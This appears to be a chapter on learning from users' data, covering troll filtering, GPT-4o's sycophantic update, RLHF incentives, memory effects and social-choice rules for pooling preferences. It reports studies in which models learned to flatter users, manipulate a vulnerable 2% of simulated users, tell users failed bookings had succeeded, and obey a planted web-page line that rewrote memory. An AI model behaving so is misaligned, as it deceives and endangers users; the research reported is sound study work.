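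To find out how much damage trolls do, Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix, which trains a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, on labels that users provide. They took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled, a tenth of them unsafe, and divided them among imaginary users, about ten messages each. In the main experiment, half the users were helpers, whose labels were all correct, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Each classifier was trained on 200 messages and tested on 1,000 new ones with reliable labels. The score gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would produce an error rate of 50%.

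The filter that worked best against these trolls has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Train a classifier on the other parts and use it to predict the labels in the part set aside. Repeat this until every message has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
3. For each user, work out the share of labels that differ from the predictions. If the share is above a threshold, drop everything from that user.
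4. Among the remaining users, drop the individual messages whose labels differ from the predictions.
5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

The error rate was 4% with only helpers and no filter. The table gives the results when trolls made up half the users. The last column covers trolls who sent only unsafe messages, worded to be hard for a classifier to detect, and marked them all safe.

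| Method | Error with trolls who flip 80% of labels | Error with trolls who mark unsafe text safe |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% |
| Dropping disputed messages | 19% | 31% |
| Dropping whole users | 23% | 38% |
| Dropping users, then disputed messages | 12% | 28% |
| Removing the troll data with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter removes most of the damage. It caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it flagged were good data. Dropping whole users without the extra step worked less well, partly because even trolls label some messages correctly.

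Every filter in the table did worse than no filter against the trolls in the last column. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of veiled abuse. A classifier whose training examples of veiled abuse are all labelled safe will tend to predict "safe" for such text, so the trolls' labels match its predictions.

Unfortunately, real chats resemble this harder case. People do not label their own messages as they type, so a system that learns from the messages treats them all as acceptable unless something else intervenes. For the real BlenderBot 3 conversations, Ju and colleagues therefore brought in a safety classifier that other researchers had already trained on labelled data. They scored each message like this:

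score = α × (the message's own rating) + (1 − α) × (the average rating of the sender's other messages)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a message's score depends on the message itself rather than on its sender's history. Using the sender's history identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone, because people who misbehave tend to do it repeatedly. It also means that a polite question from a habitually rude person scores lower than the same question from someone who is usually polite.

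### Who counts as a helper

Counting how often trolls' and helpers' labels disagree can separate the two groups, but it can't show which group is right, because each disagrees with the other equally often. The filter's choice between them depends on the assumption that most of the labels are correct.

That assumption fails once half the labels are wrong. If a share t of users are trolls and each flips a share f of labels, the share of wrong labels is t × f. In the main experiment this was 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so most labels were still correct. Ju and colleagues found that without a filter, the error rate rose to roughly 50%, no better than guessing, once half the labels were wrong. If trolls flip 80% of labels, that happens when they make up five-eighths of users. Beyond that point, the classifiers in step 2 would learn the trolls' standard, and the filter would remove helpers for disagreeing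 with it too often.

The researchers created the trolls in the experiment by flipping labels, so there was a right answer. Real disputes often don't have one. Suppose a user labels ten messages and marks four as unsafe, all of them jokes about the user's religion. Most other users find such jokes harmless, so the classifier predicts "safe" for all four, and the user disagrees with 40% of its predictions. A filter with a 30% threshold would drop all ten of the user's labels, including the six that nobody disputes. The filter uses only labels, so it cannot distinguish a sincere minority from a troll when both disagree with the majority.

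Meta next relied more on paid judges. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe BlenderBot 3x, which they trained on conversations from the public site. They first tried the obvious approach of adding all the human messages, good and bad alike, to the training of a smaller version of the model. Its score on an automatic measure of quality fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. One likely reason is that some of the messages were bad. Another is that people talk to a chatbot differently from how they want it to talk to them, so even courteous users may be poor models for its replies.

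They then trained reward models to label single messages good or bad. A model trained on 94,428 thumbs up and thumbs down from the public was right 80.7% of the time. Filtering out suspicious users raised this only to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 judgements from crowdworkers, about a quarter as many, was right 88.8% of the time, and adding the filtered public judgements raised this to 89.2%.

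The crowdworkers' clear lead in these figures came from a test that favoured them. Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the unanimous verdict of three annotators, so public ratings that departed from the annotators' taste counted as mistakes, whatever the reason. Crowdworkers rated as good 46% of the bot's messages that members of the public had flagged as inappropriate. Some of those flags were surely mischief, but others may have come from people with a stricter sense of propriety than the crowdworkers, and the data don't show which were which.

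Labelling participants "adversarial" involved a similar judgement. Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier and a cut-off of 5% flagged messages per conversation, which put about 30% of participants in that group. They admit that the split is relatively arbitrary. In a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, two flagged messages would exceed the cut-off.

Filtering is still defensible. Judges rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, against 85.3% for its predecessor, and the newer model also gave safer answers to hostile users. No reasonable standard of fairness requires a developer to let its system learn slurs from 4chan. But Meta got these results by deciding whose judgement defines a good message, and it made that decision before the system learned anything from the public.

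### Deciding whose data gets in

Developers of the large chatbots also train in batches, so they can choose whom to learn from, as Meta could. Grok remains closest to the live public. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reported in June that Grok still trained on American users' posts by default. Regulators can also affect whose words shape a model, even when their objection has nothing to do with trolls or rudeness. In November 2026 Ireland's data protection authority asked X to stop training models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, including material about people other than its users. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* says X had suspended the practice.

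A developer that writes down its model's values should therefore also write down its rule for admitting data. Parts of that rule can have neutrality of justification. People of almost any outlook could accept a limit on how much one account counts, or a ban on dictating a bot's words to strangers, because neither depends on whose opinions are right. A rule against learning from "unsafe" messages is different when it is applied to the jokes about religion, because somebody has to decide whether the model should learn from the offended user or the amused majority. A developer that leaves this decision to a threshold sides with the majority. It can at least check which groups of users have their messages filtered out most often, and have people read those messages before discarding them.

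## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025: rewarding what users like

A developer can train a chatbot on the responses users approve of instead of on what users type, so nobody has to decide whose messages the chatbot should imitate. OpenAI moved in this direction in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering people.

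### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

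OpenAI called the fault sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or good for them. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out the same week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI also said that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and promised more ways to personalise the chatbot.

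OpenAI gave a second, more specific explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

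OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, although its model specification discouraged it. The company went with the users' reactions and later said this had been the wrong decision.

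Users' approval therefore served both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. A test of whether people like a model is unlikely to catch one that has learned to please them too much. Fortune reported a guess by Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that people prefer flattering answers when they compare two replies side by side but hate flattery once it is everywhere.

### How a second reward changes the winner

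OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. When the rewards conflict, their weights determine which answer scores highest. OpenAI gave no figures in its explanations of the update, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to spend their savings on opening a café. A candid reply points out that the rent alone would exceed the likely takings, while a flattering reply praises the user's courage. The main reward scores accuracy and helpfulness. The second reward is the predicted chance of a thumbs up, multiplied by a weight w:

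total reward = main reward + w × chance of a thumbs up

| Reply | Main reward | Chance of a thumbs up | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Flattering | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The main reward scores the candid reply 0.15 higher than the flattering one, so the candid reply wins when approval has no weight. The flattering reply scores 0.40 higher on approval, which gives it a 0.20 advantage at a weight of 0.5, enough to win by 0.05. It wins at any weight above 0.375, because 0.375 times 0.40 equals 0.15.

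A small lead in reward can make a large difference to behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a chatbot on a reward model. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the two café replies start out equally likely and β is 20, the main reward alone makes the candid reply about 20 times as likely as the flattering one. Giving approval a weight of 0.5 makes the flattering reply 2.7 times as likely as the candid one.

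Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. For 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. So training on human preferences can also make a model more likely to correct people, depending on what the raters preferred.

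Meta has published figures from a similar change to a live product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, added a reward for the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on its replies. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. When hearts had a weight of 0.1, users left 9.7% more of them and the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. When the weight was 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%.

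Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to include goodbyes in its replies. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the higher weight, and the model sometimes repeated it every turn to users who were not leaving. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A reward like this lets a few enthusiastic users determine how a chatbot talks to other people who ask it about tax or car repairs, even before a developer decides how to combine ratings from users who disagree.

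### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Before OpenAI's update, researchers had shown in simulation that training a model on users' approval could produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. They trained it on conversations that these simulated users had rated very high or very low, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

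They used four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the model learned to encourage them. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed where they could not see it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In the third, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with those opinions, however extreme.

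At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in this way. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice and left only 2% open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise the 2% from cues in their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users would hide this kind of harm, much as OpenAI's favourable user tests hid a milder fault.

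The usual precautions only partly helped. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy model, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations stopped the booking chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The experiment has important limits. The models were small by today's standards, with at most 27 billion weights, and no real people rated the answers. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot and to reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment cannot show how common such people are. They also tested the 2% case only in the therapy setting. But the experiment shows that training can teach a model to single out a small group if its members rate answers differently and the model has some way to recognise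 them, and a chatbot with memory has many.

More recent models can also treat vulnerable people differently. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants for a business that had given them a sales goal, and 14 followed it. The nine open models pushed the goal in 54% of replies, compared with 14% when they had no goal. They did so 10 percentage points more often with customers who mentioned money trouble than with otherwise similar customers, and 7 points more often with those who mentioned distress. The businesses' instructions caused this behaviour, and users' ratings played no part, but training on approval could exploit the same ability. The one model that didn't follow the goal, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies, which shows that a developer can largely prevent the behaviour.

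### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Recent measurements suggest that training on human preferences contributes less to sycophancy than many researchers have thought. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three open model families at each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, they already reached at least 92% of their later sycophancy scores. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

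In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models and found that the stage at which sycophancy appears depends on which behaviour one measures. Even models trained only to predict text leaned towards an answer suggested in the question. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent at that stage, but it appeared in every version that had further training.

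These findings suggest that ratings don't create sycophancy from nothing. They are consistent with OpenAI's account, in which a new reward strengthened a tendency that another reward had been limiting.

Who gives the ratings also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. It calculated how often people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers who imagined they had written the requests, and 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from people in five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement was harmless, because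 the user was right.

When the user made an unsound moral claim, the Chatbot Arena figure rose to 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment figure was slightly negative. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own messages, since they may share the mistake that a good reply would correct. People who give a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT are always rating replies to their own messages. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but the two collections differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

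### Influence through memory and conversation

OpenAI's plan for more personalisation lets users influence the model without retraining it. In May 2025 the company said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later studies have found one, at least on test questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited them to agree with something doubtful. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message, the models wrongly agreed more often, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Every model got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). The users were invented, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to user profiles, not how often real users meet the problem.

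*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when they used stored notes about a user than when they read the earlier chats in full. This may be because a short note keeps the user's mistaken belief but leaves out the discussion around it. When *PersistBench* (2026) removed the memories altogether, sycophancy fell substantially in all five models tested, but the failure rate was still about 30%.

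A stored preference can do harm even when it is accurate. Cahyono (2026) tested five models in *Remembered as Brief* on 100 everyday scenarios in which the assistant's memory held a fact that made the user's question riskier than it looked. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to mention carbon monoxide. Cahyono then added one line to the memory saying the user prefers short, simple answers. The table shows how often the models left out at least one critical point.

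| Model | Without the preference | With the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Depending on the model, 78–96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The preference for less text also affected answers to questions that depend on the user's values, such as whether a family should travel by train or plane. With the preference, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%, which the models almost never did otherwise. These users had asked for less text, but not for the assistant to choose for them.

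The preference need not come from the user. After summarising a web page that contained one planted line addressed to AI assistants, Gemini and DeepSeek always saved a note to memory that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. They then left out something critical in 93% and 84% of later answers, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the line. AI models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the large differences come from changing a single line of memory.

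Users can also shift the values that a model expresses during one conversation. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten-turn conversations between three open models and another model that played the user. The ten scenarios set concern for others against power, or independence against security. The researchers tested 570 combinations of model, scenario and steering, and estimated the assistant's values from its internal activity at each turn. Without steering, all three models leaned towards concern for others and independence. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow.

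In some cases, the researchers steered the assistant towards one value while the user pushed for the opposite one. The value that the model already favoured won in 39 of 48 such cases, whether the user or the researchers pushed for it. A user who shares the model's leanings can therefore get their way more easily than one who doesn't, even if both argue equally hard. The users were again simulated, and nobody checked the estimates of values against human judgement. But if the pattern holds for real people, letting each user pull the model in their own direction isn't neutral in effect, even though it treats all users the same way.

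### Which approval, and when

The case for training on users' approval is serious. Han and colleagues note that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for learning from users' own conversations and comments, and reports that the resulting replies suited individual users better. People usually know whether an explanation helped them or a joke annoyed them. A developer that overrules them needs a reason, and claiming to know what is good for them relies on a contested view of the good.

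Flattery can look neutral, since a model that agrees with everyone does not favour the left or the right. Shapira and colleagues note that the bias they describe is towards whatever the user believes, so it can appear on both sides of the same issue. But if the trumpeter and the early sleeper each consult a flattering chatbot, it will tell both of them that they are in the right, which does not help settle the quarrel. In one of their tests, Yang and colleagues checked for this fault by giving a model both sides of the same dispute and seeing whether it absolved each narrator.

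Respecting users' judgement also requires knowing which judgement to respect, because someone may enjoy praise for the café plan today and wish a year later that the chatbot had mentioned the rent. Users also judge replies without knowing what is wrong with them. In the booking experiment, they approved of a lie because they could not see that the tool had failed, and the person with the generator cannot mark down a reply for omitting a warning they don't know is missing. These ratings measure how users felt about a reply and are weak evidence of whether it was accurate.

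Ignoring users would be a poor remedy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing their influence can also stop a model from changing its answer when they are right. Replacing users with an AI judge does not remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 agreeable-sounding values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. A small model trained on such rules agreed wrongly in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. A company that writes "be supportive" in its specification can therefore get some flattery even if it uses no feedback from users.

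In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs up, but they don't necessarily reflect a more considered judgement. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a reward partly because people who left more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, and training on hearts produced a bubblier, less helpful model. Asking people for their judgement later also has problems, since few would reply and the chatbot's advice may have shaped how they look back on their choice.

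A model specification should therefore state which user judgements count, for what purpose, and how long after the answer the developer collects them. An immediate thumbs up is reasonable evidence about tone or length. For advice on the café, the developer would learn more by asking the user again once the café's accounts are available. A stored request for short answers should determine how the model words a warning, but not whether it gives one. User approval should never count as evidence that a booking went through.

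## Combining many users' preferences into one model

A developer that knew which of a user's judgements to trust would still have to combine them with those of other users, who want different things. The obvious fair rule is to count everyone equally. Such rules are the subject of social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers have recently begun applying its results to chatbots.

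A developer first has to decide whether to count messages or users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users who disagree about whether it should adopt option A or option B. Ten heavy users send 90 messages each in favour of A, and 90 light users send one message each in favour of B. Option A then has 900 of the 990 messages, or 91%, but only 10% of the users. A plain training run, which weights every message equally, would learn A, while a developer that weighted every user equally would choose B.

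There is some reason to give heavy users extra weight, since they know the chatbot better and have to live with its habits. But the 100 users are already a selected group that leaves out everyone who reads the chatbot's output without using it, such as a teacher marking essays. Paid raters are also a selected group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining their views, which is different from following society's preferences.

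### Two symmetry conditions and a coin toss

Voting theorists precisely define two kinds of equal treatment. One is anonymity, which means that the outcome does not change if voters swap ballots. Counting messages violates anonymity. If the ten heavy users swapped opinions with ten of the light users, A would still have ten supporters, but they would send only ten messages and A would lose.

In voting theory, a rule is neutral if it treats all options alike, so that relabelling the options relabels the outcome in the same way. A rule that keeps a chatbot's present behaviour unless two-thirds of users vote to change it satisfies anonymity, because it treats all users alike, but it isn't neutral, because it favours the present behaviour.

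In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, lets one extra vote break a tie, and never hurts an option for gaining a vote. When the votes are equal, the first two conditions force a tie, because any reason for choosing one option would apply equally to the other. One more vote for either option must then make it win, and further votes for it cannot undo that, so the option with more votes always wins.

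May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule between two options, but it allows ties, and a default has to pick one option. Of the two neighbours with the thin wall, the trumpeter votes for music after nine and the early sleeper votes for quiet. Suppose a rule picks quiet. If the neighbours swap ballots, anonymity requires the rule to pick quiet again. But with one vote on each side, swapping the ballots has the same effect as swapping the names of the options, so neutrality in voting theory requires the rule to pick music. No rule that always picks a winner can satisfy both requirements when the vote is tied like this.

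A coin toss can treat both neighbours and both options equally. Each option has the same chance of winning, and swapping the ballots or the options' names doesn't change that. One neighbour still loses once the coin lands, so the toss does not have neutrality of effect.

Chatbots already choose their words partly at random, so a developer could make one choose between two replies with equal probability, but ordinary training does not produce equal odds. If raters split evenly and the two replies earn equal rewards, the formula behind the café example multiplies both starting probabilities by the same factor. A chatbot that was four times as likely to recommend quiet before this training would still be four times as likely afterwards, so the text it learned from earlier would in effect determine which reply it favours.

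### Equal votes, different winners

With three options, the symmetry conditions no longer determine a single rule. For example, users might vote on what a chatbot should do when somebody asks its opinion of a new tax. It could give an opinion (a), set out the arguments on each side (b) or decline to answer (c). Suppose 60% of users rank these a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a.

Giving an opinion beats each alternative by 60% to 40%. Voting theorists call an option that wins all its pairwise contests a Condorcet winner, and many people would say it should win the election. The Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, instead compares average win rates:

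| Option | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, give an opinion | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b, set out the arguments | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| c, decline | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The Borda count therefore chooses b. Both methods satisfy voting theory's conditions of anonymity and neutrality, and people of any political outlook could accept the reasons for either. The case for a is that most users prefer it to any other option, while the case for b is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of users rank a last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and mentions the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

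For a default that reaches everybody, b seems a good choice because it avoids the option that many people like least. However, b's win depends on c, which no user ranks first. If the developer drops c from the vote, a wins. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, any method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking must sometimes let a third option affect the order of two others, if the method respects unanimous preferences and gives no single voter control.

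Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three groups of equal size rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*, each option loses to another by two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. This cannot be true of every population, since a larger sample from the 60/40 population would only confirm that *a* wins, so it must depend on how varied people's preferences are.

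A maximal lottery extends the coin toss to handle cycles. It assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or mixture would beat it on average. In the cycle, it gives each option a one-third chance, and in the 60/40 case it always chooses option a. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a standard model of how people choose, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons has a smaller worst-case loss of total satisfaction than this lottery. But a chatbot that used it might give one person an opinion on the tax and refuse to give one to the next, which would be hard to explain to either of them.

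### What a reward model does with pooled votes

Developers who train on ratings seldom choose a voting rule explicitly, but their training method can amount to one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a standard reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

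The result follows from the way the model fits its scores. A reward model predicts votes from the gaps between its scores, and in the tax example no three scores can reproduce all three pairwise results. The best fit instead matches each answer's average predicted win rate to its average observed win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the answer with the best average gets the top score. Fitting the 60/40 votes gives b a score 0.31 above a, and c a score 1.24 below a:

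| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | The fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 42% |
| a against c | 60% | 78% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

The model therefore predicts that most raters prefer b to a, although most of them chose a. If the chatbot is equally likely to give either response before training, and β is 20 as in the café example, training makes it about 450 times as likely to set out the arguments (b) as to give an opinion (a).

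Seemingly minor choices about the data can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the labels on each pair of answers to the majority verdict and treat disagreement as noise. A reward model trained on those verdicts ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which puts answer *a* first again. Theorists have found other conditions under which training follows majorities, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* cites one such result, for data in which a single evaluator labels each comparison.

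Real reward models also cannot score every answer independently. They use the same weights for all answers, so fitting one comparison can worsen the fit to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The proof does not establish how often this happens, but it means that the Borda result describes an ideal case.

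Where the Borda count does apply, people can gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the tax example, supporters of a could pretend to like refusals more than a summary of the arguments. This would lower b's average without affecting a's, and a would win if slightly more than 20% of all users did it. A filter for hostile users, like the one Meta tested, could not easily catch them, because their ballots would look like those of people who sincerely prefer refusals.

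### Strength of feeling

An equal vote also doesn't reflect how much is at stake for each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Poorer students may then miss out on money they need to attend college.

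Suppose reading about the grant lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of students and raises it by twenty points for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points but loses the vote by four to one. The developer cannot see the points, because a comparison records only which reply a person preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always rank the options by average satisfaction, even with unlimited data.

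According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under some conditions, reveal enough to pursue goals other than total satisfaction, such as favouring answers that please everyone moderately over answers that delight half the users and disappoint the rest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists the down-weighting of minorities among the known faults of standard training and proposes a way to build such goals into a model. But a developer that gives more weight to strong feelings rewards people for having or claiming them, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The grant is an easy case because most people can see why the poorer students need the information. When two sides both feel strongly about abortion, a developer has no agreed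 scale for comparing the strength of their feelings.

### Who writes the ballot

The choice of options can affect the result as much as the votes do. Language models often produce many wordings of the same answer, and the Borda count is sensitive to these near-duplicates. If the pool in the tax example contains four equally popular wordings of a, and one each of b and c, the average win rate is 54% for each wording of a and 52% for b. Option a now wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

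Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to others, but somebody still has to define similarity. A computer may treat two replies about the tax as near-duplicates because they differ by one word, even though an economist would consider them opposites. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research in this area still treats answers as unrelated candidates, as in an ordinary election.

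A more basic problem arises when the answer people want is missing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers raters only secular replies, we cannot tell from their votes how many wanted a religious one.

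Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four replies, including a balanced one and two that leaned towards opposite values, such as tradition and secular reasoning. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English replies clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

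The usual way of collecting ratings would hide this mismatch. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. Existing training methods could then learn preferences that they had largely missed with ordinary samples. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons, which they published as Community Alignment.

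Another AI model classified the replies and was 80–91% accurate on examples the researchers had labelled, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also chose which values to test, drawing on earlier work on the World Values Survey. Someone who cares most about a different value, such as the treatment of animals, could still find no reply that reflects it. Even so, their survey shows that a perfectly representative group of raters can produce an unrepresentative model if the developer shows them too narrow a range of replies.

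### A constitution from public votes

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let the public write principles for an AI model as well as vote on them. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges replies against a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers compiled a constitution from the public votes and trained a model on it.

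The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they judged offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275. They also provided 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

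The Polis method sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller agree with one statement, while 80% of each group agree with another. The first has more support overall, about 83% of participants, but it scores 0.57 and the second scores 0.64. The rule satisfies anonymity because the groups come from the votes. But each group counts equally, so a member of the smaller group has more influence than a member of the larger one.

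The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95. This made the two constitutions easier to compare, but the company's document therefore determined the length of the public's. The effective cut-off was a score of 0.723.

This process required more than a majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of majority rule. Even a statement with unanimous support in the larger group needed support from about 72% of the smaller group to be included. But this rule protects only groups large and distinct enough for the software to find. Members of a small religion who were spread across both groups could not have blocked any statement.

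About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and tended to encourage good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored about the same on tests of mathematics and language. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, gender and disability.

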